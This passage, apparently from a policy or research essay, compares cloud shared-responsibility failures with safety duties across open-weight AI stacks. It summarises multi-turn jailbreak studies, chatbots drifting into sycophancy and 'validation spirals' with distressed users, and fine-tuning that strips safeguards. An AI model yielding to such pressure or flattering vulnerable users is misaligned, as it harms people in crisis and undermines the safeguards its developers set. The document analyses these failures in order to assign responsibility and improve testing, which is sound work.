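A simpler reading of most of these cases is that the division was clear and customers didn't do their part. Yonatan Amitay of the security firm Vulcan Cyber told Data Center Knowledge that user error and misconfiguration cause 95 per cent of cloud breaches, though Amitay also thought Microsoft should have fixed OMI itself. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, covering the second half of 2025, attributes 83 per cent of compromises to stolen or misused identities and says that Google's underlying infrastructure remained secure.

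This is a fair account of the open buckets, Capital One's firewall and the Snowflake passwords. The customers knew, or could easily have found out, that these tasks were theirs, and many other customers managed them. Capital One was a large bank with its own auditors. The account doesn't fit OMIGOD, where experts disagreed about who was responsible, and it is plainly wrong about the stolen Microsoft key.

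The percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a division leaves a difficult task to customers, every failure at that task counts as a customer error, even when the provider could easily have prevented it. Google's figure describes how attackers got in, not who could most easily have kept them out. Some 165 organisations left the same gap, which raises the question of why a password alone was enough to log in.

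So the customers were at fault in three of the cases, but the providers were still better placed to prevent the next one. The providers' later changes suggest that they came to a similar view. It is less certain how well those changes worked, since AWS's announcements give no figures for how many exposures or thefts the new settings prevented.

### Testing the cloud's conditions on open weights

The cloud division depends on five conditions, and an open-weight stack meets some of them only when a company runs the model as a service. The table compares an application builder that runs downloaded weights itself with one that pays an inference host.

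| Condition | Builder runs downloaded weights | Inference host runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks can be separated | For some tasks | For some tasks |
| Each party controls what it must secure | The builder does, but the base model developer loses control at release | The host controls the version it serves |
| Each party can see enough | The builder can, but the developer gets no usage data | The host can, if its contract permits |
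| The supplier can repair or withdraw the product | No | Yes, for the host's own customers |
| A contract links the parties | Often only a licence | Between builder and host |

Some tasks can be divided as cleanly as patching. A host can secure its servers without knowing how the model was trained, and an auditor can check those servers separately. Keeping a long conversation safe is harder to divide. In the wellbeing app, the eightieth message depends on the base model, the fine-tuning, the guardrail and whatever the app has kept from earlier in the chat, so a failure may come from a combination of causes, as it did at Capital One. Investigators there could identify a wrong firewall setting, but a series of slightly over-reassuring replies would give investigators much less evidence.

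Someone who downloads a model's weights has more control than any cloud customer. AWS's customers cannot change the hypervisor, but an application builder can retrain the model. The base model developer cannot alter copies on other people's machines. The builder's control isn't enough reason to make them responsible for everything after release. Azure's customers also had full control of their virtual machines, and it didn't help them secure a program they had never heard of. Similarly, the company behind the wellbeing app could in principle change any of its model's weights, but that control is of little use if the fine-tuning made the model less safe in long chats and nobody told the company.

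The base model developer also sees far less than a cloud provider does. After the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft could trace the forged tokens through its own systems and identify the other victims. The developer of a downloaded model receives no usage data, so it depends on other people's reports to learn which products exist and which have a problem.

The builder is in a better position than the Commerce Department was, because it runs the model and can log every conversation without buying a premium licence. But it has to start logging before anything goes wrong, find somebody to review the logs, and protect messages that may be very intimate. It also rarely sees the training data and can't assume that an independent auditor has examined the model for its intended use.

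The fourth condition, that the supplier can repair or withdraw its product, fails most completely for downloaded weights. In June 2023 Microsoft cut off the hackers' access by cancelling the stolen key centrally, and customers didn't have to install anything. An open-weight developer has no such central control, so it can only offer fixes as optional updates. Cloud customers were slow to adopt optional updates even when AWS or Microsoft could identify and contact them.

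Replacing a model is also a bigger step than installing a patch. The new version may behave differently in every conversation, and a fine-tuner who adapted the old one has to repeat the training and the tests, so a careful builder might reasonably wait. The builder also benefits from this control, because nobody can change the model without its knowledge and its users get the version it tested.

Safe defaults still carry over to open weights, but the developer has to build them in before release. AWS's 2023 change to S3 covered only new buckets, much as a safer model protects only those who download it. But AWS could still contact the owners of old buckets and change the service they used, whereas a model developer cannot later add a missing protection to copies already downloaded.

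The last condition is a contract. Open weights usually come with a licence, but the developer may have no list of who accepted it and no payments to stop. When Microsoft found another flaw in OMI, it could notify the affected Azure customers directly. A model developer can post a warning and hope that builders read it. But a supplier may still be sued by people it has no contract with. Many of the people suing Snowflake dealt only with its customers, and the judge has let negligence claims against Snowflake proceed.

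An inference host restores much of the cloud arrangement. It knows its customers, has contracts with them, receives the text of their conversations, and can replace or withdraw a faulty model for all of them at once. But the base model developer has these powers only if it runs the service itself. They are also weaker than a cloud provider's, because a customer who prefers the old version of an open-weight model can download it and run it elsewhere, whereas AWS's customers cannot go on running its copy of a service it has withdrawn.

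## Why safety across a conversation does not divide neatly by layer

A cloud customer's users cannot undo a hypervisor patch by typing. In a chatbot, however, every component works on the same growing text, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next.

### What each component receives

Because the application resends the conversation with every message, the model can connect a question about painkillers with something the user wrote an hour earlier. But it receives only what the application sends, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models hold up in long arguments, had to restrict the small open-weight Olmo 3 models to the ten most recent turns. If the wellbeing app trimmed conversations this way, it would drop the user's first messages, including her answer when the app asked whether she was safe.

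A guardrail may receive even less. If the application passes it only the latest message, it receives the question about painkillers without the earlier messages, and the question looks like many harmless ones.

| Component | What it receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the application adds | Whatever the application cut or never stored |
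| Guardrail | The latest message, the last few, or the whole exchange | Earlier messages, account history |
| Inference host's servers | The full text of each request | The user's identity and, usually, links between conversations |
| Application | The whole conversation, the account and earlier conversations | How the model was trained and tested, unless its suppliers publish this |

What the application remembers also changes how the model behaves. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and tested models with and without that context. Stored user profiles had the largest effect on how readily models agreed with people, increasing agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A builder who adds a memory feature can therefore make the chatbot more sycophantic without anyone changing the model or the guardrail.

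Memory can also make a chatbot safer. OpenAI reports that its safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs into later conversations, improved safe responses by 39 per cent in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in tests about harm to others. It designed the difficult test cases itself and did not publish the rates before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how many unsafe responses remain.

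### How acceptable replies add up

In the wellbeing app, agreeing once that a user's friends have let her down is ordinary sympathy, but agreeing twenty times in a night may persuade her to stop calling them.

*TherapyProbe* (2026) found something similar in three mental health chatbots. All three passed tests in which a user mentioned suicidal thoughts directly, but failed when a simulated user disclosed them indirectly over several turns. The most common failure was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot kept reflecting the user's feelings back without helping them see the situation differently. The study used software to search for failures, so the results don't show how often real users would encounter them.

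The chance that a conversation contains a plainly harmful reply also grows with its length. If each reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of being plainly harmful, about 39.5 per cent of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To bring that down to 1 per cent, the model would have to fail only about once in 5,000 replies.

The base model developer and the fine-tuner largely determine the risk per reply, but the application builder decides how long a conversation may run. If the risk is 1 per cent per reply, the risk per conversation is about 4.9 per cent with a limit of five replies and 39.5 per cent with a limit of fifty. A developer and a builder could therefore reasonably judge the same model differently.

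A guardrail can miss a gradual problem for a different reason. Suppose it scores each message separately for risk, from 0 to 1, and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. It will never act on a conversation of hundreds of messages if each one scores 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch this conversation, but it would also block every harmless message about a bad day that gets the same score.

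Adding up the scores and stopping a conversation when the total reaches 3 would end this one at the tenth message, and would also end a harmless chat at the sixtieth if each message scored 0.05. An average over the last ten messages would separate the two, but somebody has to store the scores, choose the limit and decide what the app does when a conversation reaches it. The guardrail vendor can write software for this, but the application has to identify which messages are from the same conversation.

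### Why replies are not independent

The 39.5 per cent figure is based on the assumption that one reply has no effect on the next. But the model receives its earlier replies as input, and a concession in one can make another more likely. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model that had given in to a user often kept agreeing in later turns.

Salmani and Lewis provide more direct evidence. They tested three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, by having a second copy of each model press the first for a harmful answer. On the first turn, 85 to 100 per cent of replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 per cent by the sixth reply and 15 to 44 per cent by the fifty-first. If every reply had carried the same independent risk of being unsafe, these figures would have stayed level.

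The simulated user's messages became milder over time, but the replies did not recover. This suggests that the models were responding to the history as well as to the latest request. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a mildly worded message can still serve a harmful goal, and the earlier hostile text may have influenced the classifier that judged the replies. The study also covers only two harmful requests. Most of the decline came early, which helps anyone who can't test hundreds of messages. On one request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points by the sixth reply and another 18 over the next 45.

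Lu and colleagues found that how far a model moved from its trained character depended mostly on the latest user message, and much less on how far it had already moved. But users write their messages in response to the chatbot. If it encourages a lonely person to dwell on a grievance, the person's next message will probably dwell on it more, so the conversation can still get steadily worse.

Dependence can make the simple calculation too high or too low. Suppose each conversation has 50 replies, and one conversation in 50 goes wrong halfway through, with every later reply harmful. The average risk per reply is still 1 per cent, but only 2 per cent of conversations contain a failure. A developer who tested only first replies would find nothing wrong. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each reply, about 83 per cent of conversations contain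 a failure. A builder therefore cannot work out the risk to its users from the per-reply average or a test of first replies alone.

### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

The most direct comparison of single prompts with conversations across open-weight models comes from the networking and security company Cisco. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 separate prompts to each of eight models. They then had another AI model pursue 96 forbidden goals in conversations averaging five to ten turns, adapting its messages to each reply. They counted a conversation as a successful attack if it achieved its goal.

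The average attack success rate was 13.11 per cent for single prompts and 64.21 per cent for conversations. The last column of the table shows the second rate divided by the first.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
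| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM 4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give ratios of about 1.7 to 8.5. The number of conversations behind the rates is also unclear. The paper reports 499 "across all models", which would be only about 62 per model. But trying each of the 96 goals with each of Cisco's five strategies takes 480 conversations, so 499 may be the number per model.

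Cisco sells protection against these attacks and ran the tests with its own product. It states in its disclaimer that one purpose of the findings is to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". This is a reason to check the methods carefully, though the findings could still be right. A bigger concern is that Cisco used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both to write the attacks and to judge whether they had worked. Cisco argues that this made the assessment objective, but also warns that the results may include false positives and negatives.

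The comparison also gives an attacker several chances in a conversation but only one with a single prompt. If every turn were a fresh attempt with a 13.11 per cent chance of success, at least one of seven turns would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, which is close to Cisco's average. This calculation is rough, because early turns may only prepare for later ones. It also fits some models badly, predicting 69 per cent for Gemma when Cisco measured 26 per cent. But it shows that the jump from 13 to 64 per cent doesn't by itself mean that models become easier to attack as a conversation continues.

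Gemma, the best performer in conversations, has only one billion parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion. A model that small may not be capable enough to produce a usable harmful answer, and a judge could count this as safe behaviour. Cisco instead takes the result as a sign of Google's emphasis on safety. Google's much larger Gemma 4 had the lowest final safety rate of the three models in Salmani and Lewis's tests, though these are too different from Cisco's for a direct comparison.

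Cisco similarly attributes the other gaps to each developer's priorities. Its evidence is mainly what the developers wrote about their models. For example, Meta told builders that they were "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms. Cisco presents this explanation as an inference, and a comparison of eight models that differ in size, age and training can't confirm it. The statements still show that some developers expected builders to do much of the safety work.

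### The same weakness in closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) repeated the comparison for Cisco on 15 closed models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations. Attack success rates in conversations ranged from 7.89 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30 per cent for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74 per cent on single prompts to 24.68 per cent in conversations, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10 to 73.35 per cent.

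The closed models' average rate was lower than the open-weight models' in conversations, at about 28 per cent against 64, but higher on single prompts. Neither result supports a ranking of open against closed, because the two studies used different prompts, tested models from different dates and counted different things. The first counted whole conversations, while the second counted attacks, which averaged nearly five per conversation. The second study does show that keeping the weights private doesn't prevent the problem.

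Cisco's tests also show that models sometimes do better in conversations than on single prompts. All three Amazon models did much better, with Nova Lite's failure rate dropping from about 64 per cent on single prompts to 29 per cent in conversations. This may be partly because Cisco chose some of its single prompts for their difficulty. Still, a builder who picked a model by its single-prompt score could overestimate or underestimate its safety in conversation.

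Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, cut the success rate from 88.30 to 43.47 per cent. A closed provider can make such a setting the default for all its customers. With downloaded weights, each builder or host chooses the setting, and many may not know that it affects safety.

But open weights give builders some options that customers of a closed model don't have. Lu and colleagues tested a method that limits how far a model's internal activity can move from its usual helpful character. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to push two open-weight models out of character, without reducing their scores on four tests of ability. Anyone who runs the weights, including a host, could apply this method, but a guardrail vendor could not because its software has no access to the model's internal activity.

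Both Cisco studies tested models, and the second explicitly leaves out the instructions and filters that a finished product would add. Their rates therefore don't show how often attacks succeed against real apps, or cover users who aren't attacking anything.

### Long conversations without an attacker

Real chat histories give some support to OpenAI's 2025 admission that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. This may mean that safeguards weakened, or that such messages keep people talking longer. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the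 study can't show how common these patterns are among users generally.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by some of the same researchers, changed the length of the history directly. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply for each. When they added another 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on flattery.

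The earlier replies in these histories came mostly from GPT-4o, so the newer models were continuing conversations they might never have produced themselves. The researchers list this as a limitation, but the same situation arises when an app replaces its model and keeps its users' chat histories. The supplier of the new model would have had no part in the earlier replies.

Choosing a model on one measure can also be a mistake. The open-weight Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model in *DelusionEval*, with sycophancy in 9.9 per cent of its replies. Yet it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

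*SPINE* tests how models respond to a user who is stubborn and wrong but means no harm. A second AI model plays this user for up to 25 turns, disputing a fact or defending a stereotype, and the conversation ends if the tested model gives in. Depending on the model and the type of question, the instruction-trained models gave in within five turns in 0 to 57 per cent of conversations, and within 25 turns in 20 to 97 per cent. Where a model's reasoning was visible, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the cases that Tang and colleagues examined. In those cases, better information would probably not have helped, because the model already had the facts.

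DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 50 of 100 factual questions within five turns and on 92 within 25. This cumulative count can only rise, so it doesn't show that resistance weakens. The model gave in on 26 of the 50 remaining questions over the second five turns, but on two of the remaining ten over the last five. Those ten may have been the questions it knew best. The conversations may also be atypical. *FIGS* (2026), a competing test, describes them as "near-continuous cross-examination", which isn't how most people talk to a chatbot.

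Some models become more careful over time. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, sent one a day, from a fictional user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 began to treat this as a possible mental health problem on day 5, and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models never did, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. The user's symptoms grew more obvious as the script went on, so the length of the conversation may not be why some models recognized the problem later. Each model went through the script only once.

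Recognising the crisis did not always lead to a suitable response. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant was consistently treating the crisis as clinical, yet it offered a great deal of comfort and never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. A guardrail for forbidden content would block little in comforting messages, and a developer checking whether the model had detected the illness would record a success.

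*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, also found exceptions. The rate at which a model's reasoning gave way to pressure fell from 61.40 per cent in one turn to 56.73 per cent over several for Mistral-Small-4, and from 37.13 to 10.85 per cent for Grok 4.2. Decline in long conversations is common enough that a builder should test for it, but it varies too much between models and behaviours to assume a standard rate.

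### Tracing a failure to a component

Safety does not divide neatly by layer because a model can behave differently depending on where someone uses it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT's models in the chat product with the versions OpenAI offered to software developers. The study used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user raised conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. GPT-4o directed the user to outside help 40 times more often in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse overall in the chat product, though the difference was smaller.

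The researchers assumed from their reading of OpenAI's documentation that the underlying models were identical, but they couldn't check. When they tested the same developer version two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

Downloaded weights don't change in this way, so open-weight stacks are easier to investigate in one respect. After a bad conversation, the company behind the wellbeing app could replay the user's messages through the original base model and the fine-tuned version, with and without the notes from earlier chats, and compare the replies. It could also check the score the guardrail gave each message. No other party has everything needed to do this. The comparison would be imperfect, since the user might have written something different after a better reply.

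The replay might also show more than one cause. Suppose the base model handles the fortieth reply safely and the fine-tuned model doesn't, but the fine-tuned model does when the application stops cutting off the first messages. Then the failure required both the fine-tuner's training and the builder's trimming. Either company could have prevented it, and the replay would not show which of them should have.

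## What base model developers and fine-tuners can and should answer for

A replay can show that fine-tuning made a model less safe, but by then the base model developer can do very little about it. The provider of a closed model can still withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could not fix the copies people already had.

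Base model developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. They choose the training data, train the model to behave safely, test it, decide who gets access and when, and disclose the weaknesses they know about. Some of these measures remain effective much longer than others once other people have the weights.

### Which safeguards survive release

The most durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested this with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, reports that filtering can be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training at resisting later attempts to train harmful abilities into the model. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the experiment, report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing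 needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering does not always work. OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective in gpt-oss. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation.

Filtering has a more basic limitation for conversational safety. Casper and colleagues conclude that it gives lasting protection when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but not when they try to change a tendency, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. The wellbeing app didn't need dangerous knowledge to tell a user for the twentieth time that her friends had let her down. A developer could hardly filter out sympathy and reassurance and still have a model anyone would want for supportive conversation.

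Developers shape tendencies mainly through safety training, which is much easier to undo. Researchers who design tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps (rounds of small adjustments to the weights), according to Casper and colleagues. Longer-lasting methods tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Even resistance to thousands of steps may not stop anyone, because running them might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

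| Developer's measure | What can undo it after release | Value against gradual decline in a long chat |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Supplying the missing knowledge, or extensive retraining | Small, because the problem is behaviour |
| Safety training | A short run of further training, deliberate or not | Direct, as long as nobody changes the weights |
| Staged release | It ends when the weights are public | Gives the developer time to find and fix problems |
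| Disclosing known weaknesses | Nothing, but builders may not read it | Lets builders test for the problem or limit the chat |

Most of this research is about attackers, and the company behind the wellbeing app is not one. If a builder runs the weights as published, the safety training stays intact. Training for long conversations therefore helps honest builders more than the results on tampering might suggest. A developer can train on whole conversations, judge the fortieth reply as carefully as the first, and include cases where the right answer depends on something the user wrote an hour earlier. Fine-tuners can do this too, but each would have to repeat the work.

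The evidence that such choices matter is indirect. The models in the *DelusionEval* experiment varied widely in how often they discouraged self-harm or violence. But they also differed in many ways besides their safety training, so the variation shows only that models need not all behave the same way in long, troubled conversations.

### What developers test and what they leave to others

Testing an open-weight model only as released can miss what happens after somebody changes it. In its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how well the model resisted manipulative prompts, but noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust.

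Few developers have published tests of modified models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, one from each organisation. Six organisations mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after being retrained to cause harm. None mentioned staged release or ways of tracing modified copies. The researchers warn that developers may have done work they did not report. They also left out ordinary safety training and testing, so their count does not show how many developers test long conversations.

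Developers differ in how openly they leave safety to others. Cisco quoted Meta's statement that builders are "in the driver seat" and Mistral's statement that its model had no moderation mechanisms. Builders can tell from either one that they have safety work to do. Mistral's is more useful because it identifies a missing safeguard, but neither describes how the model behaves after 80 messages.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises Meta and Mistral for how little they had published. Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had offered a framework for moderating users' input but no further tests of what its models could do. OpenAI did more with gpt-oss, but its tests of retrained versions covered biological and cyber misuse, so a company choosing a model for lonely or distressed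 users would learn little from them.

A developer that leaves conversational safety to builders should at least give them what they need to handle it. It could report how safe the model's replies are at the first, tenth and fortieth turns, and the length of the longest conversation it tested. If it stopped testing at twenty turns, it can say so in one line of the model card, the document that usually accompanies the weights. The wellbeing company would then know that an 80-message chat was longer than any the developer had tested.

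### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The choice of release channel is the developer's last chance to act on what it has found, and the developer does not have to publish the weights on the day it announces a model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August.

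Z.ai's model card, also called *GLM-5.3*, suggests why the company hesitated. The new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. During that training, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Its score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), which quotes the researcher, also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks.

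Safety training is part of an open-weight model's weights, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it is the only mitigation that still applies after release. Anyone running GLM-5.3 on their own machines has to supply the screening and monitoring themselves. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. In October Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, mainly because people can freely download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

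The delay still had some value because it gave security teams a head start with a tool that could find flaws in their own software, and it gave Z.ai time to look for problems. It is less clear how Z.ai used that time. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, write that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is a statement Z.ai posted on 14 August, which can only describe the company's plans.

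A similar delay could help with conversational safety, although Z.ai's reasons were about hacking. While a developer hosts a new model itself, it can study long conversations from users who consent, and retrain the model if its replies get worse as conversations go on. It can't see the conversations people have once they run their own copies. Two weeks would probably be enough to detect that a model becomes too agreeable within an evening, but not that it encourages dependence over several months.

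### Green, yellow and red zones

Under the framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote together, developers should place a model in one of three zones before deciding how to release it.

| Zone | Judgement of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for versions that others may make from it | Publishes the weights, with basic safety practices, documentation and monitoring through feedback |
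| Yellow | Tolerable only with added protections from the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users or researchers, or offers the model only through its own servers while it decides about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Developers choose a zone by weighing the settings in which people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the damage. The framework has no formula for combining these factors. It recommends a lower limit on dangerous abilities for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot rely on controlling access later. If a model turns out after release to belong in the red zone, the developer can't undo the release, and other organisations have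 to help limit the harm.

To meet the condition for the green zone, a developer has to consider a model's likely modifications as well as the model itself, so it cannot dismiss every fine-tuned version as someone else's concern. Tse and colleagues want developers to try harmful modifications before release and measure what the altered model can do.

But the framework would probably not have prevented the conversation in the wellbeing app. It applies only to models near the frontier of ability, and its red lines cover large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation. A model that slowly becomes too reassuring with one unhappy person at a time could easily be classed as green. Its developer would then owe builders documentation and a way to report problems. Both are useful, but they leave open whether anyone has to test long conversations.

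Tse and colleagues also write that open weights shift risk management "downstream to users and communities", but elsewhere they describe the work of reducing risk as moving upstream to the developer's early training and outward to the wider ecosystem. The two descriptions are consistent if the developer has to do more before release because it can do so little afterwards. Who is accountable when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes remains an open question in the framework.

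### How harmless training data can weaken safety

Fine-tuners can damage a model's safety without meaning to. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that training a safe model on common, harmless datasets could make it less safe. Tse and colleagues still list this as one of the main accident risks of open weights.

Later work has not solved the problem. Casper and colleagues include harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. Tse and colleagues cite a related result on "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers recovered such knowledge from models trained with leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning them on as few as ten unrelated examples.

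A likely explanation is that fine-tuning rewards a model only for matching the new examples. Suppose the fine-tuner behind the wellbeing app trained its model on thousands of warm, supportive replies. If few of them showed the model disagreeing with a user or urging her to call a doctor, the model could become less likely to do either, even if the fine-tuner had removed every harmful reply from the data. The steeper decline that *JMedEthicBench* found in medical models is consistent with this explanation.

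A fine-tuner may weaken a model's safety without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which users did this accidentally, and warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect such changes. For example, a model might pass a standard test by refusing a plainly forbidden request, even though it had become slower to mention a helpline.

A more useful test would run the same long conversations through the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the later replies. It needs enough conversations to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the fortieth reply is unsafe in 5 per cent of conversations with the original and 10 per cent with the fine-tuned model. Running 100 conversations with each would produce about 5 failures against 10, a gap that could easily be chance. With 1,000 conversations each, a result of 50 against 100 would be very unlikely to be chance. Simulated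 users make a test of this size affordable for many companies, though somebody should read a sample of the conversations to check the automated grading.

If the new version is less safe, the fine-tuner can add examples of the safe behaviour to its training data and test again. It should also publish the comparison, including any decline it could not fix. A builder choosing a model for its warmth would want to know how much less safe it became when it was made warmer.

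Fault is easier to assign when someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards, and WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that this has recently become far more accessible. Whoever removes the safeguards is responsible for that change, and takes on more responsibility by publishing the modified model, because users with no technical skill can then download it. A builder who knowingly put such a model in a wellbeing app could not reasonably blame the original developer for its missing refusals.

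### When a modified model becomes the fine-tuner's own

A fine-tuner that changes a model enough should answer for the whole model. European Union rules treat a company that significantly modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one. Tse and colleagues give the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission described this threshold as indicative and can revise it.

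A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Suppose the wellbeing app's base model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

The fine-tuner uses 10,000 supportive conversations of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens:

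- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The fine-tuner would have to do roughly 83,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Deliberate tampering falls short by a similar or larger margin. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with $50 of computing would pass the one-third mark only if the original model had cost less than $150 to train at the same prices.

The Commission's threshold has some advantages. Compute is easier to measure than behaviour, and a high threshold spares thousands of small fine-tuners the duties of a company that trains models from scratch. Heavy retraining is also more likely to give a model new abilities. But the threshold cannot identify the fine-tunes that weaken safety, because very little training is needed to weaken it. Nor can it identify unsafe compressed models, which store the weights less precisely so that they run on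 smaller machines. The *GLM-5.3* page lists 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tunes. Compression may involve no training, yet Casper and colleagues include it among the changes that can impair a model's safety.

For conversational safety, it makes more sense to hold fine-tuners accountable for what they changed. If the original model's fortieth reply in a conversation was already unsafe, the base model developer should answer for it, although a fine-tuner who finds the fault should say so. If the reply became unsafe only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuner should answer for it, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The same would apply to someone who publishes a compressed version of the model.

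This works only if somebody has tested both versions, and even then responsibility can be hard to assign. A base model might pass every test as released but lose much of its safety after almost any ordinary fine-tuning. Each fine-tuner would have caused the decline in its own version, but the developer would have published a model that was unusually easy to damage. Before release, the developer could fine-tune the model on a few typical harmless datasets, such as customer service chats or medical questions, and report how much safety it lost. Fine-tuners would then know what to look for and would have a much weaker excuse if they ignored the warning.

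### Does responsibility follow control?

The case for placing most of the responsibility downstream is that it should fall on those who can still prevent the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Model developers control training and release, product builders control what the finished system can do, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible for it, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its own code.

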